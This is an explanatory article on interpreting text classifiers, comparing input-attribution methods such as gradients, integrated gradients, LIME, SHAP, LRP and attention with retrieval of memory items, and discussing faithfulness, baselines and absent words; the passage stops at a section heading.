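# Explaining a text model's prediction by scoring the input's words or by retrieving items from a memory

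## What does it mean to find the salient words?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or positive and negative. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which developers train on labelled examples instead of writing rules. Training produces a very large set of numbers, and nobody can look up in them why a given text was put in a given class. Interpretability research tries to explain such predictions. For text, an explanation often consists of a few salient words, which are words it presents as important for the prediction, whether or not they occur in the text itself.

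Researchers look for salient words either in the input text itself or in a store that all inputs share. Input attribution scores each word or phrase in the text by how much it contributes to the prediction. Retrieval searches the shared store, which might hold phrases from the training data, and returns the entries that best fit the text.

Suppose a classifier labels this restaurant review positive: "The service was slow, but the good soup made up for it." Attribution might pick out "good". Retrieval might return "great food" and "excellent taste", neither of which the reviewer wrote. *SelfExplain* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) uses "the good soup" and these two retrieved phrases to illustrate a classifier that gives both kinds of explanation. The rest of the review is invented for this example.

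### From words to a class

The classifier first cuts the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *Protected QL-Memory* (Nti, 2025) represents a document as a sequence of integers between 0 and V − 1, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Each integer selects one row of a learned table. The row is a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and the row for "good" is the same in every review.

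*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer of a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, adds to each token's vector. Attention blocks add information from other tokens, and feed-forward blocks add the result of a further computation on the token's own vector. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "good" also contains information from "soup" and perhaps from "slow". This mixing makes finding the words that mattered a research problem, because the final step of the classifier no longer has separate words to work with.

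The encoder is the part of the network that turns tokens into these final vectors. Many classifiers then keep a single vector for the whole text and multiply it by a matrix to get one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. If the review scores 2 for positive and −1 for negative, the probability of positive is e² / (e² + e⁻¹), or about 0.95, so the classifier outputs positive.

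An explanation can concern either the score or the probability, and the choice affects which words look relevant. Suppose that deleting a word lowers the positive score by one point. With a gap of 3 between the two scores, as in this example, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.88. If the gap were 8, the same one-point loss would lower the probability by less than 0.001, and the word would look irrelevant to anyone measuring probabilities.

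RoBERTa and XLNet, the encoders that Rajagopal and colleagues used, predate today's large language models. Researchers now also explain general-purpose models used as classifiers. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), for instance, covers Llama 3.1 Instruct classifying tweets by sentiment and offensiveness. Such a model scores every word in its vocabulary as the possible next word, and one way to classify with it is to compare the scores for "positive" and "negative".

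### Two questions about one prediction

For a review x, the classifier gives the positive class a score f(x). In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) describe several kinds of explanation as ways of assigning credit for this same score. Feature attribution assigns a number φᵢ(x) to each part i of the input, and data attribution assigns a number ψⱼ(x) to each training example j.

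Input attribution is meant to show which parts of this input moved the score, and by how much. The number for each part is its relevance score. "Good" would presumably get a positive one and "slow" a negative one. Measuring how far a word moved the score requires a point of comparison, such as the same review with "good" deleted, and different methods choose different ones. Only words the reviewer wrote can get a relevance score. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) notes this limit for one widely used technique, layer-wise relevance propagation.

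Retrieval instead identifies the shared items that the model treats this input as resembling, or uses to label it. These are separate relations, and people easily confuse both with a third, influence during training. An item resembles the review if the network gives the two nearby vectors. The model uses an item if the item enters the computation of the label. A training example influenced the model if training without it would have produced a different f(x). Zhang and colleagues' ψⱼ(x) measures this influence, and its most literal version removes one example, retrains the model and records the difference. Rajagopal and colleagues call their retrieved phrases "influential", but they rank the phrases by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine measures resemblance, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would have judged the soup differently if "great food" had never appeared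 in its training data.

When the explanation is a similar example, the reader also has to guess which similarity mattered to the model. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes two objects that are both red and round, where a person may think colour explains the match when the model relied on shape. Likewise, "Great food" might match the review because it is praise, because it concerns eating, or because it is an adjective followed by a noun. With a relevance score on "good", the reader at least knows which word was scored.

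### What a memory can hold

Retrieval searches a memory, whose entries are called memory items. Rajagopal and colleagues parse every training sentence, store each phrase the parser finds, and represent it by the average of its words' vectors. In *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, Card, Zhang and Smith (2018) instead store whole training examples with their labels. A whole example, such as a review, gives the reader context but doesn't show which part of it matched the input.

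Items can also come from outside the training texts. *Memory networks for consumer protection* (Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that detects unfair clauses in online terms of service. Its memory holds legal rationales, sentences in which experts explain why a type of clause may be unfair. One covers clauses that let the provider end the contract without giving grounds. An item like this can state a reason, whereas "Great food" is one more instance of praise, and the reader has to infer what it has in common with the soup.

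Other memories hold vectors that the network has learned. A prototype is a learned vector that stands for a typical text or phrase. People can't read a vector, so developers show the real example nearest to it. Poché and colleagues use the term more widely, for any sample that represents a class or a dataset well. The vocabulary can also serve as a memory. A language model already has an output vector for every word it can produce, so comparing an internal vector with all of them gives a ranked list of words. For the review, that list might start with "delicious".

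### Inside or outside the prediction's path

Two memories with identical contents can support very different claims, depending on their place in the computation. If deleting a memory and rerunning the classifier could change the label, that memory is part of the computation that produces the prediction.

Card and colleagues' classifier is a clear case of a memory inside the path. It has no softmax at the end. The encoder places the review at a point h and each training example at a point hᵢ, and the probability of class k is

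P(y = k | x) = Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = k] · w(h, hᵢ) / Σⱼ w(h, hⱼ),

where 1[yᵢ = k] equals 1 if example i has label k and 0 otherwise. The weight w is e raised to minus the squared distance between the two points, so near examples count for much and far ones for almost nothing. Imagine a memory of three reviews: two positive ones at distances 0.5 and 1, and a negative one at 1.5. Their weights are about 0.78, 0.37 and 0.11, and the probability of positive is 1.15 / 1.25, or roughly 0.92. The training examples and their weights account for the whole of the last step. They do not account for the distances, and Card and colleagues concede that it remains hard to explain why the network weights the examples as it does.

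Ruggeri and colleagues' classifier also uses what it retrieves, in this case legal rationales, to decide whether a clause is unfair. SelfExplain instead computes the label from the encoder's vector for the whole review, without using its memory. During training, a small second classifier learns to predict the same label from the retrieved phrases, and its error has a tenth of the weight of the main error in the reported runs. The memory therefore helps shape the encoder, but deleting it after training would not change any label.

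Someone can also add a memory to a finished classifier by searching its training data for the review's nearest neighbours. Poché and colleagues point out that distances between raw inputs are informative about the data but hardly about the model, which is why later methods measure distance between the network's internal vectors. Card and colleagues caution that even these neighbours only approximate how an ordinary classifier works, because it doesn't use them to make predictions.

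A memory inside the prediction path can affect the label, but does not always do so. Nti trained a small document classifier with a built-in memory and then tampered with the memory. On an artificial diagnostic task, swapping memories between documents produced an accuracy gap of more than 86 percentage points, so the memory did hold usable information. On real news articles and reviews, erasing or swapping it changed the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, by less than 0.002, because the classifier could reach its answers without it. Nti's memory is a matrix that the network writes anew for each document, so the result does not transfer directly to shared stores, but *Combining Transformers with Natural Language Explanations* (2021) reports the same behavior with a store of legal rationales. One of its models correctly flagged a clause that sends all disputes to arbitration while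 barely using its memory.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A developer who displayed the top memory item as the reason for that last prediction would mislead people, however sensible the item looked. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people.

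Explanations are dangerous when they are plausible but not faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin level, but the prediction really depends on the weekday of the appointment. A physician who finds the explanation reasonable has no reason to look further. Testing whether people make better decisions with the explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the highlights on content words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented how the model made its prediction.

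A highlight can also be faithful but useless to a reader. Some classifiers consist of a selector, which picks out words, and a predictor, which receives only those words. Their highlights are faithful by the usual standard because the predictor sees nothing else. But *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that the selector could pass on commas for one class and full stops for another, and the predictor could learn the code. To test whether something like this was possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network on only the positions of the highlighted words. For three published systems, this network got between 35% and 42% of news topics right, compared with 25% for guessing. The positions therefore carry information about the class, but the experiment doesn't show whether the predictors use it.

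Retrieval deserves particular suspicion here because its items are often fluent phrases that people wrote. The user studies that Poché and colleagues review generally found that similar examples convinced people more than other forms of explanation did. "Great food" would look like a good reason for a positive label even if a program had drawn it at random from a list of compliments.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and so must be inaccurate somewhere. Researchers have not settled how to measure that degree. Nobody can observe the model's reasoning process directly, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

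### Local and global explanations

A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns the model's overall behaviour. Relevance scores for the soup review are local. Retrieval is harder to classify. Rajagopal and colleagues call their retrieved phrases a global explanation because the phrases come from the entire training set, yet the search starts from one review and its results apply to that review. Finding "great food" here doesn't show whether the classifier relies on similar phrases in other reviews. Learning that would require running the search on many inputs and counting how often each item appears. A model with a small set of prototypes is quicker to check, since an auditor can read the whole set before the model receives any reviews.

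Relevance scores for the review depend on the review, the classifier and the chosen point of comparison, while retrieved items also depend on the contents of the store. If someone adds ten thousand new restaurant reviews to a store that the classifier doesn't use to make its prediction, "tasty broth" may displace "great food" at the top of the list of retrieved items, even though the review, the classifier and the label stay the same.

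## How does input attribution score the words of a text?

Consider a classifier whose positive score depends on only two words:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂).

Here x₁ is 1 if the review contains "great" and 0 if it doesn't, and x₂ records the same for "wonderful". Either word is enough to raise the score to its maximum of 1, and the other then adds nothing. For a review that contains both, some attribution methods give each word 0 and others give each word 0.5, even though anyone can see from the formula how the classifier works.

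Many of these methods aim to divide a fixed total among the words. The total is f(x) − f(x′), where x is the text and x′ is the attribution baseline, an "empty" input that stands for the absence of the words. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the term completeness for the property that the relevance scores add up to this total. If the baseline is a review with neither word, its score is 0, so a complete method's relevance scores must add up to 1.

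### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient is the slope of the score, or how fast the score changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. In a real network, each word's vector has one slope for every number in it, and these slopes have to become one relevance score. Ferrando and colleagues give two usual ways to do this:

φᵢ = ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖  or  φᵢ = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ,

where ∇ᵢf(x) is the list of slopes for word i and xᵢ is the word's vector. The first formula takes the length of the list. A length is never negative, so it shows how sensitive the score is to a word but not in which direction. Researchers call the second formula gradient times input. It can come out negative, so it can mark "slow" as counting against a positive label. Both formulas need one forward pass, which computes the score, and one backward pass, which computes the slopes for all the words at once. No other family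 of methods is cheaper.

With both words in the review, x₁ + x₂ is 2, well above the threshold of 1. A small change to either input doesn't change the score, so both gradients are 0, and so is gradient times input. This problem is called saturation. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. A slope near zero can therefore mean either that a word is irrelevant or that the evidence is already so strong that a little more or less of it barely changes the score.

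Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the slope over the whole route from the baseline to the text:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The developer chooses a baseline, places evenly spaced points on the straight line between it and the text, and computes the gradient at each point. A word's score is its average gradient multiplied by the difference between the word's value and its baseline value. In the example, both words' values rise together from 0 to 1. Each word's gradient is 1 until the values reach 0.5, where their sum reaches the threshold, and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.5 and each value changes by 1, so each word scores 0.5.

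These scores add up to 1 because, for any smooth function, adding up the slopes along a route gives the total rise. Sarpong and Commey say that 20 to 300 points are usual, and each one requires a forward and a backward pass. In text, a point halfway between the vector for "great" and the baseline vector doesn't correspond to any word, so the method collects slopes at inputs that never occurred in training. Ferrando and colleagues mention later variants that adapt the route to account for text being discrete.

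### Removing words

Anyone who can run the classifier can also delete a word and see what happens. Occlusion, as researchers call this, gives word i the score

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i).

Scoring each word by how much the model's output drops when that word is deleted takes one forward pass for the full text and one for each word, so a review of 100 words needs 101. The method doesn't need access to the inside of the network. If a review contains both "great" and "wonderful", and either word alone is enough to keep the model's output at 1, deleting just one of them changes nothing. Each word therefore gets a score of 0, although deleting both would lower the output to 0.

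LIME, a widely used method, deletes words in many random combinations instead. It runs the classifier on each shortened text and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. The fit minimises

Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − φ₀ − Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ)²,

usually with a penalty that keeps the number of scored words small. Each z is one shortened version, zᵢ is 1 if the version keeps word i, and π(z) is the version's weight. The fitted φᵢ are the relevance scores, and the cost is one forward pass per version.

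The two-word review has four versions. Without the penalty, each word scores 0.5 if all four versions have the same weight. Each word scores 0.2 if the full text has weight 1, each version with one word missing has weight 0.5, and the version with neither word has weight 0.1. As the weight of that last version shrinks towards zero, so do the scores, because the only version in which the words make a difference then has little effect on the fit. The choice of weights can therefore decide whether "great" looks important, although few readers of a highlighted review will ever see those weights.

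Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The words are the players here, and v(S) is the score when only the words in the set S are present. For a text of d words,

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out word i. The formula is easier to follow as a procedure. Add the words to the empty text one at a time in a random order, note how much the score rises when word i arrives, and average this over all orders. If "great" comes first it raises the score by 1, and if it comes second it raises it by 0. Its average is 0.5, and by symmetry "wonderful" has the same.

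Calculating Shapley values exactly requires scoring every subset of words. Twenty words have more than a million subsets, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact evaluation generally infeasible for longer texts. The standard software, SHAP, has a general-purpose mode called KernelSHAP that samples subsets and fits the same kind of linear formula as LIME. It weights the subsets so that a fit to all of them would give the exact Shapley values. In *INTERPRETO*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) describe a software library with ten attribution methods. They put a typical explanation at 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which takes seconds.

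### Passing the score back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and hands it back layer by layer until it reaches the words. A unit j that holds relevance Rⱼ divides it among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ,  with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from i to j. The total stays the same from layer to layer, and the whole procedure costs about as much as a gradient.

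Unlike the scores from the methods above, LRP scores depend on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes. Suppose a network computes the same function as before using two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and outputs h₁ − h₂. With both words present, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 1. The rule assigns a relevance of 2 to h₁ and −1 to h₂, and each word receives 1 from h₁. How the relevance of h₂ is divided depends on how the developer treats the constant −1 in its formula. If only the words receive a share, each gets −0.5 from h₂ and ends with a score of 0.5. If the constant also receives a share, it gets the entire score of 1 and both words end with 0.

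The rule has several variants, and developers often use different ones in different layers. Transformers also need special rules for their attention blocks. According to Sarpong and Commey, one common variant gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input in simple networks without such constants.

### Why the scores disagree

| Method | "great" | "wonderful" | Meaning of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
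| Gradient, gradient times input | 0 | 0 | Effect of a tiny change near the actual text |
| Removal of one word | 0 | 0 | Fall in the score when only this word goes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with neither word | 0.5 | 0.5 | Effect built up while both words appear gradually |
| LIME, with the two weightings above | 0.5 or 0.2 | 0.5 or 0.2 | Slope of a linear fit to shortened versions |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | Average rise when the words arrive in random order |
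| LRP, with the two treatments of the constant | 0.5 or 0 | 0.5 or 0 | Share of the output handed back through the network |

All of these numbers are correct answers to the questions in the last column. A customer-service manager who wants to know whether the review would still count as positive without "great" should look at the removal score, but that score would badly mislead someone who wants to know which words express the praise.

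In a second example, Sarpong and Commey use the function f = x₁x₂, which is 1 only if both inputs are present, as with two words like "must" and "see" that count only together. Integrated gradients and Shapley values again give each input 0.5, so a reader can't tell from the scores whether either word is enough alone or both are needed. Removal distinguishes the two cases, giving 0 and 0 in the first example and 1 and 1 in the second, but its scores add up to 0 or 2 instead of 1, the total to be shared.

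Disagreement of this kind is common with real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.) Sarpong and Commey argue that such a result is little evidence about the model unless the methods share the same baseline and the same notion of an absent word. Before treating a disagreement as real, they would check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units of text, then compare the baselines, then measure the sampling error.

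That advice is sensible for researchers, but users rarely have one of these precise questions in mind. It also doesn't make the scores reliable for predicting how a model would behave on a changed input, which is often what users want from them. Ferrando and colleagues report a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP and integrated gradients can be unreliable for this purpose.

### What stands in for an absent word

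Integrated gradients, Shapley values and removal all need a way to represent an absent word. In text, the developer can delete the word, cover it with a special mask token, replace its vector with zeros or an average vector, or substitute words from other texts. This choice affects what the scores measure. If the baseline for the two-word review already contains "wonderful", the total to be divided is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1), which is 0, and integrated gradients gives both words 0. For "must" and "see", if the baseline already contains "must", "see" gets the whole score.

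None of the options is neutral. Many programs use zeros by default, but a network doesn't necessarily process a vector of zeros as a missing word, just as an image classifier doesn't necessarily process black pixels as missing. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which replacing a zero baseline with an average one in integrated gradients could change whether most features counted for or against the prediction. One remedy is to average the scores over many baselines drawn from real data, which multiplies the computation by the number of baselines.

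Deleting a word is also different from ignoring it. Suppose "great" and "wonderful" always occur together in the training data, in a fifth of all reviews. Deleting one of them produces a review unlike any the classifier has seen, so its score may be arbitrary. To ignore a word instead, we can let v(S) be the average score of real reviews that contain the words in S. Any review that contains "great" then also contains "wonderful", so either word alone raises the expected score from 0.2 to 1, and each gets a Shapley value of 0.4.

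Researchers disagree about which version is right. According to Sarpong and Commey, some prefer deletion because the average confuses what the model uses with what merely occurs alongside it, while others object to judging a model on inputs it will never receive. Deletion also has a practical risk. Sarpong and Commey cite Slack and colleagues, who showed that a developer can train a model that discriminates on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP produce, so its explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

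### An objection from logic

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue against any use of average scores for v(S). One of their examples has two abstract features, which we can replace with words in a hypothetical classifier of customer emails. The classifier gives a score of 1 whenever an email contains "refund". Without "refund", the score is 1.5 if the email contains "please" and −0.5 if it doesn't. The email to be explained contains both words, and all four combinations of their presence and absence are equally likely.

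The score averages 0.75 over all four combinations, 1 over the two that contain "refund", and 1.25 over the two that contain "please". Adding "refund" first therefore raises the average by 0.25, and adding it after "please" lowers it by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding "please" first raises the average by 0.5, and adding it after "refund" changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Yet whenever the email contains "refund", the score is 1 whether or not it also contains "please".

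Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the average used for v(S). Their v(S) is 1 if keeping the words in S guarantees the same prediction whatever happens to the rest, and 0 otherwise. "Refund" then gets 1 and "please" gets 0. "Great" and "wonderful", either of which guarantees a score of 1, still get 0.5 each.

The example proves that a word can decide a prediction and still get a SHAP score of 0. The paper also includes examples with continuous functions, so the problem isn't limited to abrupt rules. How far it undermines SHAP depends on what a user means by importance. The 0 for "refund" is a correct average of a rise and an equal fall, so a user who wants to know what pushed the score above its usual level could accept it. But "the words that mattered" probably more naturally means the words the prediction depends on, and a user looking for those could not accept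 the 0.

There is less evidence on how often this happens. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings with those of their own tool, nuSHAP, on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. They report essentially no correlation, but the average overlap among the top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.84 on the small iris dataset to 0.00 on the digits. Iris has only four features, so some overlap there is inevitable. The comparison also treats nuSHAP as the standard and includes no text models. For complex models, nuSHAP's guarantee can be checked only on a sample of inputs, which is much weaker than a guarantee over every possible review.

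### Do attention weights explain anything?

Transformers contain numbers that look like ready-made relevance scores. Each attention block consists of several attention heads, and each head gives every token it reads from a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. The head's output is

Σⱼ aⱼ · (xⱼW),

where aⱼ is the weight on token j, xⱼ is the token's current vector and W is a learned matrix. Reading off aⱼ costs nothing extra, since the model computes it anyway, and a picture of the weights is easy to understand.

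One argument against this practice comes from a 2019 study by Jain and Wallace. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) summarises their findings: attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and other measures of importance, and they could often change the weights substantially with little effect on the output. The two-word example suggests one way this can happen. If a head transforms "great" and "wonderful" into the same vector, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same output as 0.1 and 0.9, so a highlight on "great" would reflect an arbitrary split.

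The weight also doesn't account for the length of the vector it multiplies. A weight of 0.9 on a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the sum, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. And because the layers mix information between positions, a weight on a position in a deeper layer isn't a weight on the word at that position.

Defenders of attention reply that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. Sarpong and Commey attribute this position to Wiegreffe and Pinter, who treat attention weights as one plausible account of a prediction and propose tests of whether a particular pattern is credible for a given model. The alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found don't show that the model ignored its own. There is also some evidence that the weights carry information. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Serrano and Smith found that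 a weight helps predict the effect of setting it to zero, though the gradient predicts it better.

Researchers have since repaired some of the defects by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the transformed vector, or by combining the weights across layers to trace them back to the input words. Ferrando and colleagues report that these methods did well against gradient and removal methods on classification benchmarks, but that the usual way of combining layers has been criticized for its simple assumptions. Sarpong and Commey consider the debate unsettled and describe attention as at best a partial attribution. The critics of attention seem to be right about raw weights, because nothing in the design of an attention head makes the weight it gives a word equal to that word's effect on the output.

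### Models that choose the words first

A developer who is free to build a new classifier can avoid scoring words afterwards. One option is to pair a selector with a predictor in a rationale-selection model, where the selector marks each word with mᵢ = 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). Training typically minimises

prediction error + λ · Σᵢ mᵢ,

where the second term charges a price λ for every kept word. Many versions add a charge for each switch between keeping and dropping, so that the selector prefers whole phrases to scattered words. Keeping or dropping is an all-or-nothing choice and has no slope, so developers train the selector by sampling choices and rewarding the good ones, or by letting mᵢ take values between 0 and 1 during training.

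Once trained, such a model needs only one run of the selector and one of the predictor for each text. It can't explain a classifier that already exists, though, and the penalty on selected words leads it to omit words that would also have sufficed. For the review with "great" and "wonderful", one word is enough for a correct prediction, and keeping both raises the penalty from λ to 2λ. The selector therefore learns to keep just one, and which one may depend on the random numbers used to start training. A reader who sees "great" never learns that "wonderful" would have done equally well. The selector may also encode the label in its choice of words, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned.

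### From words to phrases

Attribution methods often score tokens, and a tokenizer might split "wonderful" into "wonder" and "ful". With a complete method such as integrated gradients, the developer can add the pieces' scores to get a score for the word, because this leaves the text's total unchanged. Gradient lengths are less suitable for adding, since two pieces that pull the prediction in opposite directions would both count as positive. The library of Poché and colleagues can score tokens, words or sentences, and it scores words by default because fragments are hard to interpret.

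Adding up works less well for phrases. Single-word removal gives "great" and "wonderful" a combined score of 0, but removing them together lowers the classifier's score by 1. A phrase p therefore needs a removal of its own,

φ_p = f(x) − f(x without p),

and the number of candidates grows quickly. A sentence of 20 words contains 210 unbroken phrases. A parser can reduce the list to grammatical units, as in SelfExplain, which scores phrases as part of its classifier.

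The score of a phrase still doesn't show whether its words work together. For two words, this calculation does:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

It gives −1 for "great" and "wonderful", which duplicate each other, and +1 for "must" and "see", which have an effect only together. Shapley values and integrated gradients could not distinguish these two cases. Sarpong and Commey describe extensions of both methods that calculate such joint effects for longer texts, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of words per group. They also warn against comparing scores for tokens with scores for words or phrases unless a study reports how it grouped the tokens.

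### Explaining generated text

A model that writes its answer makes a new prediction for every token, and each prediction has its own relevance scores. A 50-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt therefore yields 50,000 scores for the prompt tokens. To explain a whole phrase or sentence of the answer, researchers usually take the logarithm of its probability as f. This is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Each prompt token's score then measures its effect on that sum.

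Even for one output token, the question of why the model produced it can be vague. Suppose a model continues "The soup was" with "good". We could be asking why the next word was an adjective, why it was positive, or why it wasn't "tasty", and a single score for each input word mixes the answers together. Ferrando and colleagues describe contrastive attribution, which takes the gradient of the difference between the scores of two candidate words. If the candidates are "good" and "bad", whatever supports both equally cancels out, and the remainder concerns the choice of praise over criticism.

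Removal also works for generated text, but it takes a lot of computation when the text is long. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use as their reference a method that hides a random half of the sources, which may be tokens or sentences of the prompt, and measures the probability of the same output. After 32 to 256 such runs, the method fits a linear formula with one coefficient per source, much as LIME does. The whole process must be repeated for each new output.

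Their own method, AT2, learns once how to predict the effect of removal from attention weights. Its score for a source s is

φ(s) = Σ θₗₕ · aₗₕ(s),

where aₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to the source, averaged over the output tokens, and θₗₕ is a learned coefficient for that head. Training adjusts the coefficients until the scores correlate as well as possible with the measured effects of random removals. The method thus accepts that many heads are useless as explanations. In one example, a model has to find the shortest of three field goals in a report on an American football game. One head puts high weights on the numbers 27, 21 and 25, while others attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

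Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three small language models. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini answered questions about a given text or summarised articles. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, they traced the final answers back to its written reasoning. They used 400 examples from each of the six datasets. They measured how far the probability of the output fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of removing sources at random. AT2 consistently beat both the gradient and the plain average of all attention weights, and did about as well as the reference method with many runs. On Phi-3.5-mini the plain average did quite poorly, although AT2 used the same weights. This supports both sides of the attention dispute to some degree, since the weights contained information about which sources mattered, but simply averaging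 them didn't reveal it.

Training AT2 took about 64,000 forward passes, with 32 removals for each of 2,000 examples. Each new explanation then takes less than half the time of a forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even if the program has to recompute the attention weights. After about 2,000 explanations, AT2 has used less computation in total, including training, than a method that needs 32 passes per explanation. Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as those trained on the task itself, so a developer may not have to retrain AT2 for each task. The method requires access to the attention weights, which companies that offer a model only through an online interface generally don't provide.

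Both measures in these tests use the effect of removal as the ground truth. AT2 is trained on that effect, while the gradient and the plain average are not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with a different standard, whether the scores could help a model answer questions better. They gave the model questions from HotpotQA, each with several passages of which only two were relevant, and kept only the passages with the highest scores. Across 4,000 questions, the model's answers improved, and more so with AT2's scores than with those of the 32-run reference method or the averaged attention weights.

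## What if the decisive word is not in the text?

A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. If there are no chills and no sputum, a doctor will probably diagnose flu. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues use this example in *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) to argue that a good explanation often has to mention what is absent. A list of the patient's symptoms would leave out the absence of chills and sputum, which led the doctor to choose flu over pneumonia.

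The main argument for looking outside the input is that attribution methods can score only words in the text, but a prediction can depend on a word that isn't there. For some predictions, then, relevance scores can't identify the word that mattered. This doesn't show that finding such a word requires a memory.

Attribution by definition scores only the words in the input, so it can't give a score to a missing word, even with a carefully chosen baseline. Suppose a classifier checks whether a sentence contains "John", and the input has "today" where "John" could have been. If the baseline is the same sentence with "John" in that place, integrated gradients must give "today" the entire score, because the two texts differ only there. But almost any other word in that place would have led to the same prediction, and the developer would have had to know about "John" before choosing the baseline.

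### Do classifiers rely on absences?

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit of a network encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit is easy to build with a source of positive activation and a negative connection from whatever detects the concept. For example, the score f = 1 − x, where x is 1 if the text contains "John" and 0 otherwise, is high only for texts without the name. The constant 1 is the source of positive activation, and subtracting x is the negative connection.

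They found the same pattern in image classifiers. For each unit in the last layer before the output, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In the network VGG19, patches chosen for their low activation cut the average activation from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches cut it only to 2.68. In a vision Transformer, which was the network they tested that most resembles a modern text model, the chosen patches lowered the average from −0.14 to −0.24, and random patches lowered it to −0.18. This gap is smaller, though activations in different networks aren't on the same scale.

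Overlooking an absence can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion came with a colourful patch and no malignant one did. During training, they penalised the network for giving the patch any relevance for "benign". When they put patches on malignant lesions instead, the network recognised only 17% of those lesions as malignant, apparently because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising the patch's relevance for "malignant" as well raised the share to 43%.

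By this definition, though, almost every text encodes many absences. A positive restaurant review "encodes the absence" of "disgusting", "inedible" and hundreds of other words that would have lowered its score. Listing them would be of little use, since the review's praise explains the label well enough. The argument is convincing mainly when the words in the text don't account for the label.

Some text classes are defined largely by what is missing. A neutral review, for example, is largely one without praise or complaint. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, studied short biographies from five medical occupations. Dentists' biographies contained giveaway words such as "dental", but only half of the physicians' contained "medical" or "medicine". The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.98 for dentists and 0.80 for physicians. It may have recognised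 some physicians by the lack of words typical of surgeons or dentists, but the study didn't test this.

### The "John" experiment

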